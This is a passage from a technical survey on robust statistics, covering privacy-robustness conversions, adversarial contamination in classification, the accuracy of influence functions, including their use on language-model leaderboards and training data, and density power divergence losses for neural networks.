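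For the median of lengths between 0 and 10 metres, $\Delta$ is 10 and the noise drowns the estimate. Yet at most datasets one record hardly moves the median. We can't simply use the largest change possible at the actual dataset, because the amount of noise would then reveal something about the data. Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei, who first pointed out the connection between privacy and robust statistics in 2009, solved this problem with a procedure called *propose-test-release*:

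- It starts from a proposed bound on the effect of one record.
- It counts how many records would have to change before the bound fails, and adds noise to this count. One record changes the count by at most 1, so the noise can be small.
- If the noisy count is high enough, it releases the estimate with noise matched to the proposed bound. Otherwise it gives no answer.

For $a = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, a threshold of about 26 suffices. Privacy is only approximate because a dataset that violates the bound can pass the test by chance. A robust estimator usually passes because many records must change before it becomes sensitive. Dwork and Lei used this approach for the median, the trimmed mean, the interquartile range and regression. According to *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023), the general method is less accurate than the best possible conversion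 by a factor of about $1/a$.

### Gross-error sensitivity and the cost of privacy

Chaudhuri and Hsu (2012), in *Convergence Rates for Differentially Private Statistical Estimation*, prove that any private estimator must pay for the gross-error sensitivity of its target. Let $\rho = \frac1n\lceil \ln 2/(2a)\rceil$, which is the share of the sample that about $0.35/a$ records make up. Let $\gamma_\rho$ be the largest change in $T(P)$, divided by $\rho$, when a share $\rho$ of contamination sits at a single point. If $a < 0.35$ and $\delta < a/23$, every $(a, \delta)$-private estimator of $T$ has an expected error of at least

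$$\frac{\rho\,\gamma_\rho}{16},$$

either at $P$ or at some distribution within total variation distance $\rho$ of $P$.

The proof compares $P$ with its contaminated version. Samples from the two can be drawn jointly so that, with probability at least $1/2$, they differ in at most $\rho n$ records. A private algorithm has similar output distributions on two such samples, so it cannot be accurate for both values of $T$. The theorem needs a second distribution because an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns $T(P)$ is perfectly private and perfectly accurate at $P$.

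Chaudhuri and Hsu also construct a private estimator whose additional error is of order $\gamma/(an)$ in large samples, where $\gamma$ bounds the sensitivity. Its privacy guarantee is approximate, and $T$ must have a bounded range. The sensitivity must be bounded at every distribution near $P$, not just at $P$, because the noise depends on the empirical distribution and its neighbours.

If $T$ can take every value in an interval of length $R$, any purely private estimator of $T$ has an expected error of at least $R/(4(2 + e^{an}))$ at some distribution. The worst-case expected error is therefore infinite when the range of $T$ is unbounded, even if $T$ is the median. When the range is bounded, the lower bound shrinks quickly with $n$ and is about $R/88{,}000$ for $an = 10$.

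Their general construction is hard to compute. Avella-Medina (2019), in *Privacy-preserving parametric inference*, gives a simpler one for M-estimators, which adds normal noise with standard deviation

$$\gamma^*(P_n)\,\frac{5\sqrt{2\ln n\,\ln(2/\delta)}}{an}$$

to the estimate, where $\gamma^*(P_n)$ is the gross-error sensitivity at the empirical distribution. This gives approximate privacy if $\psi$ and its derivative are bounded, the derivative varies smoothly, $n$ is large enough, and the denominator $D$ of the influence function stays away from zero at every permitted dataset.

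The condition on $D$ allows the influence at the actual data to be used in place of the worst case. It excludes datasets such as those that form two distant clusters, where one record could move the estimate a long way. Users can't check the condition because they don't see the data, so Avella-Medina suggests letting the algorithm return no estimate when the condition fails.

For the logistic loss and standard normal data, $\gamma^*$ is about 2.42. With $a = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the formula gives noise of 0.34 at $n = 1000$, more than ten times the standard error of the estimate. At $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ the noise is 0.0005, about half the standard error. The noise shrinks almost like $1/n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ rate of sampling error, so it adds almost nothing to the total error in large enough samples.

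Bounded influence is sufficient for privacy here but not necessary. Suppose we clip all values to the range from $-n^{1/4}$ to $n^{1/4}$ and take the mean. At $n = 10^8$ the cut-off is 100, and one record moves the mean by at most $2 \times 10^{-6}$, so noise of about $4 \times 10^{-6}$ gives pure privacy with $a = 0.5$. But placing 1% of the records at the cut-off moves the mean by 1, and by more in larger samples because the cut-off grows with $n$.

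Avella-Medina concludes from constructions like this that differential privacy is a weaker requirement than bounded influence, whereas Asi and colleagues call it more stringent than robustness. Privacy is more stringent in that it must hold at every dataset, including those that no reasonable source would produce. It is weaker in that it covers only on the order of $1/a$ bad records, rather than a fixed share of $n$.

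### From privacy to robustness and back

Replacing $k$ records changes the output probabilities of an algorithm that satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter $a$ by at most a factor of $e^{ak}$. If the algorithm makes a large error on clean data with probability $p$, that probability is at most $e^{ak}p$ when $k$ records are bad. For $a = 0.5$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, ten bad records raise the probability to at most 0.00015, but for 28 the bound exceeds 1. For the bound to stay below 1 when 1% of a million records are bad, $p$ would have to be below $e^{-5000}$. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) notes that optimal private estimators often have such tiny failure probabilities if computing time is no concern, but most fast ones do not.

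Hopkins and colleagues and Asi and colleagues independently found a conversion in the opposite direction, which works for any robust estimator. For each possible output $\theta$, let $s(\theta)$ be the smallest number of records one would have to change for the robust estimator to return a value within a small distance $r$ of $\theta$. The private algorithm draws $\theta$ at random with density proportional to

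$$e^{-a\,s(\theta)/2}.$$

Changing one record changes $s(\theta)$ by at most 1. It therefore changes this expression and the normalising constant by a factor of at most $e^{a/2}$ each, which together give pure differential privacy with parameter $a$.

The result is also accurate. Outputs that would require many changes are improbable, so the algorithm most likely draws a value that the robust estimator could return after a few changes, and robustness keeps all such values near the truth. How many changes count as "a few" depends on the number of parameters $d$, because distant outputs fill a much larger volume than near ones. Let all outputs of the robust estimator have norm at most $R$. Suppose its error is at most $t \ge r$, except with probability $p$, even after someone replaces any

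$$\frac{2\big(d\ln(R/r + 1) + \ln(1/p)\big)}{a}$$

records. Asi and colleagues then prove that the private algorithm has an error of at most $4t$, except with probability $2p$. For $a = 0.5$, $R = 100$, $r = 0.1$ and $p = 1\%$, the robust estimator has to tolerate 46 bad records if $d = 1$, and about 2,800 if $d = 100$. The second requirement is impossible to meet with 1,000 observations.

Without a bound on the parameters, Hopkins and colleagues obtain approximate privacy, but they need a stronger kind of robustness. The estimator may reject a dataset, but its results must be close on any two datasets that it accepts and that differ in less than a given share of their records. Privacy has to hold at every dataset, so robustness on typical samples is not enough, though it would suffice for accuracy. Computing $s(\theta)$ can take exponential time because it involves searching over altered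 datasets. Hopkins and colleagues give polynomial-time versions for some problems, including estimating the mean and covariance of a high-dimensional normal distribution.

For a single parameter with a bounded range, Asi and colleagues show that private estimation and robust estimation are about equally hard. Under mild conditions, the smallest error achievable with privacy $a$ matches, up to a constant factor, the smallest error achievable when a share of about $\ln n/(an)$ of the data is bad. For fixed $a$, this share goes to zero as $n$ grows. The influence function is most accurate for such small shares, which is why the gross-error sensitivity appears in the rates of Chaudhuri and Hsu.

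### An adversary who sees the data

In the *bounded contamination* model, an adversary inspects a clean sample drawn from $P$ and replaces up to a fraction $\eta$ of the examples with arbitrary ones. This differs from the mixture $(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$ because the adversary also chooses which clean examples to remove.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, study classification in this model. They prove that, with high probability, their algorithm outputs a classifier whose error rate on clean data is at most $\eta + \xi$, for any chosen $\xi > 0$. The assumptions are strong:

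- The clean labels contain no noise. They follow exactly some unknown function from a known class, whose VC dimension (a measure of the richness of the class) is finite.
- The distribution of the clean inputs is fixed, and the algorithm can draw extra unlabelled inputs from it that the adversary has not touched.
- The classifier may be random, so that it sometimes tosses a coin to choose a label. The error rate averages over these tosses.

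The obvious method is to pick the function in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the corrupted sample. The true function makes at most $\eta n$ mistakes there, so the chosen one does too. But its mistakes may all be on clean examples, and it may also misclassify the $\eta n$ examples that the adversary removed, so its error rate can be as high as $2\eta$.

No method that outputs a deterministic classifier can guarantee an error below $2\eta$. Suppose 10% of the inputs equal $x_1$, and two functions in the class disagree only there. An adversary with $\eta = 5\%$ can flip half of the labels at $x_1$, so that the sample looks the same whichever function is true. A deterministic classifier is then wrong on all 10% in one of the two cases, whereas one that tosses a fair coin at $x_1$ is wrong on 5% in either case.

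The algorithm runs in polynomial time if it can call a subroutine that finds the function with the fewest mistakes. For many classes, nobody knows a fast subroutine that does this. Klivans and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm for classes that low-degree polynomials approximate well, under conditions on the tails of the input distribution. For linear classifiers with $d$ normally distributed inputs, its running time is $d$ to a power of roughly $1/\xi^2$. At $\xi = 0.1$ this exponent is around 100 if we ignore constants and logarithms, so the result is mainly theoretical.

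A bounded influence function does not give such a guarantee. The classifier with a bounded loss had zero influence everywhere, yet slightly more than 0.2% of bad data reversed its predictions. The same can happen when the clean labels contain no noise. Suppose a method predicts 1 for all inputs unless more than 1% of the training labels are $-1$, when it always predicts $-1$. If every true label is 1, the method has zero influence function and is qualitatively robust. But an adversary with $\eta = 1.1\%$ can raise its error rate from 0 to 100%, whereas Klivans and colleagues guarantee an error rate of about 1.1%.

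Even when the linear prediction is accurate, it doesn't account for everything an adversary can do. An adversary can move a share $\eta$ of the mass from $z$ to $z'$, which changes the estimate by about $\eta$ times the difference between the influences of $z'$ and $z$. This change can be twice $\eta\gamma^*$, which is why, for the median of normal data, an adversary who controls 5% of the data can cause almost twice the bias of ordinary contamination.

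Uniform stability protects against an adversary because it holds for every dataset and every choice of replaced points. For the kernel classifier with $\lambda = 0.05$, the limit of 0.2 on score changes at 1% of bad data still applies, so the error rate can rise by at most the share of inputs with scores within 0.2 of zero. At $\eta = 5\%$ the limit rises to 1. Correct scores beyond 1 do not reduce the hinge loss further, so most inputs may well have scores within 1 of zero, and the bound then allows most predicted labels to change.

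## Whether computed influence predicts the effect of changing the data

The largest value of the influence function over all possible points is a guarantee, because it covers bad data that nobody has seen yet. Computing the function only at the points of an actual dataset gives a diagnostic that shows which points a result depends on. This diagnostic is only as reliable as the match between the computed values and the actual effect of removing those points and refitting the model.

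An estimator can have bounded influence even when its computed influence poorly predicts the effect of changing the data, as the erratic sensitivity curve of the median shows. The mean has unbounded influence, yet in a large sample the computed effect of removing any one observation is almost exactly right.

### The inverse-Hessian estimate

Suppose training chooses the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss

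$$J(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i, \theta).$$

This is an M-estimator with $\psi = -\nabla L$. The denominator $D$ of its influence function is the *Hessian* $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$ at $\hat\theta$, so the influence of a point $z$ is $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$. Removing $z$ takes away a share $1/n$ of the data, which reverses the sign and gives

$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \approx \frac1n H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta),$$

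where $\hat\theta_{-z}$ stands for the parameters fitted without $z$. To predict the change in another quantity, such as the loss at a test point, one multiplies by the gradient of that quantity.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) explain in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the derivation requires a strongly convex objective, which curves upward in every direction by at least a fixed amount. This ensures that the minimiser is unique and $H$ has an inverse.

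### Leverage in least squares

For least squares, we can compare the estimate with the exact answer. Let $A = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, and let $r$ be the residual of the point $(x, y)$ from the line fitted to all the data. With the loss $\frac12 r^2$, the gradient is $-r x$ and $H = A/n$, so the estimated change in the coefficients is $-A^{-1}x\,r$.

For the exact change, let $\beta'$ be the coefficients fitted without the point and $r'$ the point's residual from that fit. Subtracting the estimating equations of the two fits gives

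$$\beta' - \hat\beta = -A^{-1}x\,r'.$$

The exact formula is therefore the same as the estimate, except that it uses the residual from the fit without the point. Multiplying by $x^\top$ shows that $r' - r = h r'$, where $h = x^\top A^{-1}x$ is the point's *leverage*. So

$$r' = \frac{r}{1-h},$$

and the true effect of deletion is larger than the estimate by the factor $1/(1-h)$. At $h = 0.5$ the estimate is half the truth.

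Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of coefficients, so with 10 coefficients and 1,000 observations the average leverage is 0.01. For a typical point, the estimate is 1% too small, but the error is large for points with unusual inputs, which are often the ones an analyst is looking for.

In the example of the mistyped length, each of the five values has leverage 1/5. Removing the 220 lowers the mean by 43.6, while the estimated reduction is 34.9. The estimate is much less accurate for the house with size 200 instead of 2, which has leverage 0.99925 in the regression through the origin. Removing that house raises the slope by 0.989, from 0.011 to 1, but the estimated increase is only 0.0007. The estimate is so small because the house has almost no residual.

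When computed on the four correct houses, the influence function overestimates the effect instead. The wrong house then has a residual of $-198$, and the influence function predicts that adding it will lower the slope by 1,056. The true reduction is again 0.989. An influence function computed on clean data can therefore identify a harmful point that appears harmless when the function is computed on contaminated data.

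### Finding the data behind a conclusion

Analysts often want to know whether a small group of observations decides a result. Trying every group is impossible even for moderate samples. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) approximates the effect of removing a group by adding up the estimated effects of removing each member. Under this approximation, the worst group of a given size consists of the observations with the largest estimated effects in the relevant direction, which a computer can find by sorting. The analyst then removes that group and refits the model. If the conclusion changes, it depended on those observations, however rough the approximation was.

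Unlike sensitivity to gross errors, this kind of fragility does not require bad data. Let $\sigma/\sqrt n$ be the standard error of an estimate. If the influences are normally distributed, removing the 1% of observations that most raise the estimate lowers it by about $0.027\sigma$. That is 2.7 standard errors at $n = 10{,}000$ and 27 at $n = 1{,}000{,}000$. A highly significant result from a large sample can therefore depend on 1% of the data even if the model is correct and there are no outliers.

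Broderick and colleagues applied the method to several well-known economic experiments:

- In Oregon, a lottery gave low-income adults access to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. One outcome was the number of days in a month on which poor health did not interfere with normal activities. The estimated effect of having Medicaid was 1.32 days, with a standard error of 0.56. Without 10 of about 22,000 responses the effect is no longer significant, and without 73 it is negative.
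- In a Mexican programme of cash transfers, reversing the effect on the consumption of poor households in the last period requires removing 697 households, or 6.6% of them. For their neighbours who were not poor, removing 30 households (0.7%) is enough, even though the original researchers had already trimmed the largest values.
- In a Mexican trial of microcredit with 16,561 households, access to credit appeared to lower business profits by \$4.55 per fortnight, which was not significant. Without 15 of the households, the effect is a significant gain of \$7.03.

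Removing a single household changes the sign of the estimate in the microcredit trial, but this is less striking because the estimate is not statistically significant, so its sign was already uncertain. The approximation was accurate in this case. It predicted that removing the household would change the estimate by 4.95, and refitting gave the same figure. The approximation works well here because the regression compares the means of two large groups, so each household has very little leverage.

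The method failed in a more complex model of seven microcredit trials. The model estimated the logarithm of the spread between countries in the effect on positive profits at $-3.10$. According to the method, removing a particular 0.5% of the observations would lower this estimate to $-4.97$. When Broderick and colleagues removed them and refitted the model, the estimate rose to $-1.60$. They had expected difficulties with such parameters because a spread cannot fall below zero, and a linear approximation does not account for that limit.

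### Points that hide each other

Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, looked for cases where such approximations fail in ordinary least squares. In one test, 1,000 points follow a line with slope $-1$ and one outlier lies at $x = y = 10^6$. The fitted slope is close to 1, and removing the outlier changes it to about $-1$. The method of Broderick and colleagues nevertheless picked one of the ordinary points, not the outlier, as the single most influential point. The outlier's leverage was almost 1, like that of the wrong house.

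Using the Hessian of the remaining data corrects for leverage and, for least squares, gives the exact effect of removing each point. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) adds up these corrected effects to estimate the effect of removing a group. But a sum of exact single effects can still be far from the effect of the group. Suppose the wrong house appears twice in the data. Removing one copy raises the slope by only 0.0004, because the other copy remains. The effects for the two copies sum to 0.0007, but removing both raises the slope by 0.99.

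Statisticians call this *masking*, and it also occurs in real data. Huang and colleagues regressed the activity of one gene on that of another in 65,539 cells. Removing 172 cells (0.26%) changes the slope from 0.536 to $-0.003$. Neither method of summing, with or without the leverage correction, produced a set that reversed the sign, even with up to 656 removals allowed. In a set of 340 house sales, both methods missed three houses with swimming pools that determined whether a larger pool went with a higher price.

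A greedy procedure, which removes the most influential point, refits and repeats, found a suitable set in every test. With 75,000 observations and 50 coefficients, it took 75 seconds, while adding up the exact single effects took 0.05 seconds. Other researchers have constructed datasets on which it also fails. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a conclusion is robust, though refitting can confirm a reversal conclusively.

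### Rankings of language models

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, applied worst-case removal to leaderboards on which people compare the answers of two language models and vote for the better one. The leaderboards use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to

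$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}.$$

This is a form of logistic regression, so the inverse-Hessian estimate applies directly. For pairs of models with similar scores, the researchers looked for the votes that most affected the difference between the two scores, then recomputed all scores without those votes.

| Leaderboard | Who judged | Votes removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
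| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

GPT-4-1106-preview lost both of the decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, to models that ranked 43rd and 45th. The gradient of a vote is proportional to the difference between its outcome and the predicted probability, so a loss to a much weaker model has a gradient almost twice as large as a loss to an equal.

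No single vote can have more influence than that, however surprising it is. The ranking is fragile because it changes abruptly when two scores cross, and the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, had nearly equal scores. The result therefore reflects the closeness of those scores more than the quality of the votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, and larger gaps between their scores would make its ranking more robust too.

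### Why the estimate fails for neural networks

Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought the inverse-Hessian estimate to neural networks in 2017. The Hessian $H$ of a network with $d$ parameters has $d^2$ entries, so it is usually too large to store or invert. Koh and Liang therefore computed $H^{-1}\nabla L$ by iterative methods that need only products of $H$ with vectors. They also made $H$ invertible by adding a positive number $\lambda$ to its diagonal, a step called *damping*. In 2021 Basu and colleagues compared such estimates with the effect of removing the point and retraining. They found that the two often disagreed, and that the agreement depended on the network's width and depth and on the penalty for large parameters.

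One reason is that a network usually has no unique best set of parameters. If its predictions depend on two parameters only through their sum, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the predictions. The loss is flat in that direction, so $H$ has no inverse. Training runs with different random starts can end anywhere along the flat direction, and the resulting networks may differ more from each other than from one trained without $z$.

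Damping makes the curvature matrix invertible but also changes the estimate. In a direction with curvature $c$, the damped calculation divides by $c + \lambda$ instead of $c$. For $c = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the estimated movement in that direction is one eleventh of what it would be without damping.

Another reason is that people often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Suppose gradient descent on the squared loss for the five lengths with the mistyped 220 starts at 0 and stops halfway to their mean of 45.56, at 22.78. Without the 220, the same procedure stops at 0.975, so removing it changes the result by $-21.8$. The inverse-Hessian estimate of this change is $(22.78 - 220)/5 = -39.4$, which would give a length of $-16.7$ metres. The formula describes a full adjustment to the removal, but training stopped after half of it.

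### The quantity that the estimate approximates

Bae and colleagues divided the disagreement with retraining into five parts:

- the difference between retraining from a random start and continuing from the trained network;
- the effect of damping;
- the effect of unfinished training;
- the error of the linear approximation;
- the error in computing $H^{-1}\nabla L$.

In experiments on classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modelling, the first three sources of error accounted for most of the difference between the estimate and the actual effect of changing the data. For most networks, the last two were at least ten times smaller. The paper concluded that the estimate is fairly accurate, but as a measure of something other than that effect.

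To state that question, let $\theta_s$ be the parameters at which training stopped and $f_\theta(x)$ the network's prediction. The *proximal Bregman response function* gives the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D\big(f_\theta(x_i), f_{\theta_s}(x_i)\big) - \frac1n L(z, \theta) + \frac\lambda2\|\theta - \theta_s\|^2.$$

Here $D$ is a *Bregman divergence*, the loss at the new prediction minus its linear approximation around the old one. For the loss $\frac12(y - f)^2$ it is half the squared difference between the two predictions. Minimising the whole expression makes the network worse at $z$ while keeping its predictions and parameters close to what they were.

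Without the middle term, $\theta_s$ is the minimiser even if training was unfinished. The matrix of second derivatives there is $G + \lambda I$, where $G$ is the *Gauss-Newton matrix*. It leaves out the curvature of the network itself and keeps only that of the loss as a function of the predictions. If the loss is convex in the predictions, $G$ has no negative curvature, so $G + \lambda I$ is invertible for every $\lambda > 0$. The linear approximation to the effect of the middle term is

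$$\frac1n(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z, \theta_s),$$

which is the damped estimate that people use in practice. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used this version for large language models.

In a kernel method, the penalty also guarantees that the inverse exists, but it is part of the training objective, so it still applies when the model is retrained. Nothing keeps a neural network's parameters near $\theta_s$ when it is retrained without $z$.

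Bae and colleagues argue that the proximal response is still useful for finding mislabelled examples, and that it is better to exclude the effect of longer training. For contaminated training data, however, the relevant comparison is with a network that never saw the bad examples. Some recent work no longer makes this comparison. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), for example, evaluates estimates for groups of examples against the proximal response, so good agreement would not show that the estimates predict the result of retraining.

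### Recent tests with retrained networks

Retraining is itself a noisy standard for judging predicted influence. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports an experiment that removed single examples from a dataset on concrete, retrained a small network with new random starts and data orders, and compared its output on a fixed input with the predicted output. The correlation was close to zero because the random variation between runs was much larger than the differences between examples. With averaging over many runs, the predictions matched the retrained networks rather well.

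Those predictions came from a method that differentiates through the steps of training, so they do not show that the inverse-Hessian formula is accurate. But they suggest that some earlier tests failed partly because the effect of one example was too small to measure. If the effect is a hundredth of the standard deviation between runs, it takes about 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it to make the standard error as small as the effect.

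*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) likewise identifies dependence on the starting point as a large source of error, and notes that averaging over several networks can help. Removing a larger group makes the effect easier to measure, but the sum of single estimates is less reliable for larger groups, because of masking and because the linear approximation has to extrapolate further.

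*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested whether influence scores at least identify the right kind of training data. The researchers trained GPT-2-type language models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). To isolate a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact about the world, they removed the sentences containing it and trained another model on the rest. If only the model trained on the full data preferred correct test sentences to incorrect ones, it had learned the property from the removed sentences. Influence scores for the correct test sentences should then rank the removed sentences highly.

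The researchers compared three approximations to the Hessian, one of which replaces it with the identity matrix. On average, the sentences with high scores were relevant to the test sentence, but they did not always contain the property itself. The results varied with the property, model size and approximation.

This test is easier than predicting the effect of a removal. Sindlinger and colleagues rescaled all gradients to the same length, as others do, to stop a few very large ones from dominating. The scores therefore rank examples but no longer estimate how much the model would change. The rankings are also limited. The same paper cites a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30 to 55% of cases. Some of the misses may not be errors, because a document can influence an answer without stating it. For a large network,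 a high score is a reason to inspect an example for contamination, but measuring the harm it did still requires training without it more than once.

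## Training neural networks with bounded influence

Finding harmful examples after training takes a lot of computation and is unreliable, so one can instead try to limit their effect during training. Consider a regression network with parameters $\theta$ and prediction $\mu(x, \theta)$. In a gradient descent step, a pair $(x, y)$ with residual $r = y - \mu(x, \theta)$ moves the parameters in proportion to $\psi(r)\,\nabla\mu(x, \theta)$, where $\psi$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $r$ and $\nabla\mu$ is the gradient of the prediction with respect to $\theta$. In linear regression, $\nabla\mu$ is $x$. The squared loss $r^2/2$ has $\psi(r) = r$, so one bad output can move the parameters arbitrarily far. Changing the loss changes $\psi$ but not $\nabla\mu$.

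### The density power divergence

Ayanendranath Basu and three co-authors proposed a family of such losses in 1998. Let $g$ be the density of the data and $f_\theta$ the density under the model. For $\beta > 0$, the *density power divergence* between them is

$$d_\beta(g, f_\theta) = \int \left\{ f_\theta^{1+\beta} - \Big(1 + \frac1\beta\Big) f_\theta^{\beta}\, g + \frac1\beta\, g^{1+\beta} \right\} dz.$$

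The last term does not depend on $\theta$, and the middle term is an expectation over the data, so a sample average can replace it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n f_\theta(z_i)^\beta\, s_\theta(z_i) = \int f_\theta^{1+\beta} s_\theta\, dz,$$

where $s_\theta$ is the score. Each point's score is multiplied by a power of the density that the model assigns to the point. The right side is the value that the left side has on average if the model is correct. At $\beta = 0$ all weights are 1 and the equation is that of maximum likelihood, which for normal errors means ordinary training with squared loss.

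For normal errors with standard deviation 1, $\psi(r)$ is proportional to $r\,e^{-\beta r^2/2}$. It rises almost linearly near zero, peaks at $r = 1/\sqrt\beta$ and then falls back towards zero, like a redescending $\psi$ without a fixed rejection point. The following figures are for the centre of a normal distribution.

| $\beta$ | Peak at residual | Largest influence | Influence at 3 | Influence at 5 | Efficiency |
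|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | infinite | 3 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 3.16 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 1.65 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 1.83 | 1.64 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 84% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.72 | 0.09 | 0.00005 | 65% |

A larger $\beta$ makes the influence of distant points vanish sooner, but the maximum influence is lowest at $\beta = 0.5$ and rises for larger values. Raising $\beta$ above 0.5 therefore lowers efficiency and improves protection only against points some distance away.

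### What the theory covers in regression networks

Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, apply this loss to networks and estimate the error scale $\sigma$ together with $\theta$. They suppose that the clean data follow the network model exactly, with independent errors from a known type of distribution. A bad output at the training input $x$ then has an influence on the prediction at $x'$ proportional to

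$$\psi(r/\sigma)\;\nabla\mu(x')^\top \Big(\sum_i \nabla\mu(x_i)\nabla\mu(x_i)^\top\Big)^{+} \nabla\mu(x).$$

The plus sign denotes a pseudo-inverse, which Ghosh and Jana need because a network's parameters are often not unique. In a linear model with $x' = x$, the product after $\psi$ is the leverage. At a given input, the influence is bounded over all bad outputs for every $\beta > 0$, but it is unbounded for normal errors and $\beta = 0$. Ghosh and Jana extend the bound to networks with ReLU units, $\max(0, u)$, by approximating these units with smooth ones. Absolute loss also bounds the influence of outputs.

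The bound holds for all inputs only if $\nabla\mu(x)$ is bounded. For a hidden unit $\phi(w^\top x + b)$, the gradient with respect to $w$ is proportional to $\phi'(w^\top x + b)\,x$. With ReLU units, this grows in proportion to $x$ wherever the unit is active. With sigmoid units and a single input, it stays bounded because $\phi'$ falls exponentially as $x$ grows. But with two or more inputs, the gradient grows without limit along any line on which $w^\top x$ is constant, just as the influence can for linear classifiers with a bounded loss. Nor does $\psi$ remove such a pair if its output lies within a standard deviation or two of the prediction. So for unbounded inputs, the bound fails in nearly all networks, whatever their activation function. If the inputs have a fixed range, as pixel values do, the gradients are bounded, but the bound on the influence may still be very large if the pseudo-inverse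 is.

Ghosh and Jana also state that the breakdown point is 1/2 for $0 < \beta \le 1$ and 0 for $\beta = 0$. The theorem concerns bad outputs that tend to infinity, and it applies to the global minimiser of the expected loss. They prove only that their algorithm approaches stationary points, which may not be global minimisers.

Even for the global minimiser, the theorem cannot hold as stated when $\sigma$ is estimated. Up to constants, the loss for normal errors is

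$$\sigma^{-\beta}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\beta}} - \Big(1 + \frac1\beta\Big)\,\mathrm{average}\Big(e^{-\beta r^2/(2\sigma^2)}\Big)\right].$$

Let $\beta = 0.5$, let the good outputs have standard normal errors, and let the other 40% of the outputs, the bad ones, come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1 around a distant value $m$. This satisfies the theorem's assumptions. A network that fits the good outputs has a loss of at least $-0.67$, while one that predicts $m$ everywhere, with $\sigma = 0.18$, has a loss of $-0.71$. The minimiser's predictions therefore diverge as $m \to \infty$, although the bad outputs are a minority. Fitting a tight cluster allows a small $\sigma$, which lowers the loss through the factor $\sigma^{-\beta}$. Such clusters occur in practice, for instance when software enters the same code for every missing value.

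### Experiments with regression networks

Ghosh and Jana simulated 1,000 datasets for each of seven functions, with 0 to 30% bad data. The table gives the average squared error on clean test data for two of the functions. The first is a wave of changing frequency, with errors of standard deviation 0.1, which they replaced with errors of mean 2 in the bad observations. The second is a surface with three bumps. Its bad observations had inputs drawn from a range ten times as wide and outputs around 10.

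| Training loss | Wave, clean | Wave, 30% bad | Bumps, clean | Bumps, 30% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.0126 | 0.4102 | 0.0048 | 0.2300 |
| Absolute | 0.0137 | 0.0256 | 0.0052 | 0.2201 |
| Huber | 0.0131 | 0.0667 | 0.0044 | 0.2244 |
| Tukey's biweight | 0.0132 | 0.0181 | 0.0066 | 0.0126 |
| Density power, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.0127 | 0.3148 | 0.0042 | 0.0913 |
| Density power, $\beta = 0.3$ | 0.0131 | 0.0140 | 0.0045 | 0.0080 |
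| Density power, $\beta = 1$ | 0.0164 | 0.0159 | 0.0118 | 0.0188 |

With bad inputs, absolute and Huber loss do no better than squared loss, for the same reason as with the house entered with size 200. The biweight and the density power loss with $\beta = 0.3$ work well because the outputs of the bad pairs are also far off, so these pairs can be recognized by their large residuals. The experiment does not include extreme inputs with inconspicuous outputs, the case that the theory leaves open.

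Training with $\beta = 0.1$ fails on the wave even though the bad outputs are about 20 standard deviations away. The formula for the loss helps explain this in a simpler case, where a constant function replaces the wave. With 10% bad outputs, the loss is lowest at $\sigma \approx 0.11$, close to the truth. With 20%, a fit with its centre shifted by 0.4 and $\sigma = 0.8$ has a loss of $-9.7$, lower than the $-9.5$ of the best fit near the truth. At such a large $\sigma$, the bad outputs are no longer improbable under the fitted model and keep most of their weight. The simulated test error for the wave also jumps between these two percentages, from 0.013 with 10% bad data to 0.116 with 20%. This can happen even with a high breakdown point, because the predictions remain bounded.

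On three real datasets without added errors, the new loss also gave the lowest cross-validated error. For concrete strength, the error was 10.9 with $\beta = 0.5$, against 14.0 for squared loss and 11.6 for absolute loss. But this measure leaves out the worst 20% of the predictions, so it does not penalise a method for predicting a minority of correct but unusual observations poorly. Ghosh and Jana recommend choosing $\beta$ by the same measure.

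### Classification and wrong labels

A classification network gives each class $j$ a probability $p_j$. Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, $-\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the observed label. As with the logistic loss, a wrong label already has a bounded effect on the class scores. The density power loss for one example is, up to a constant,

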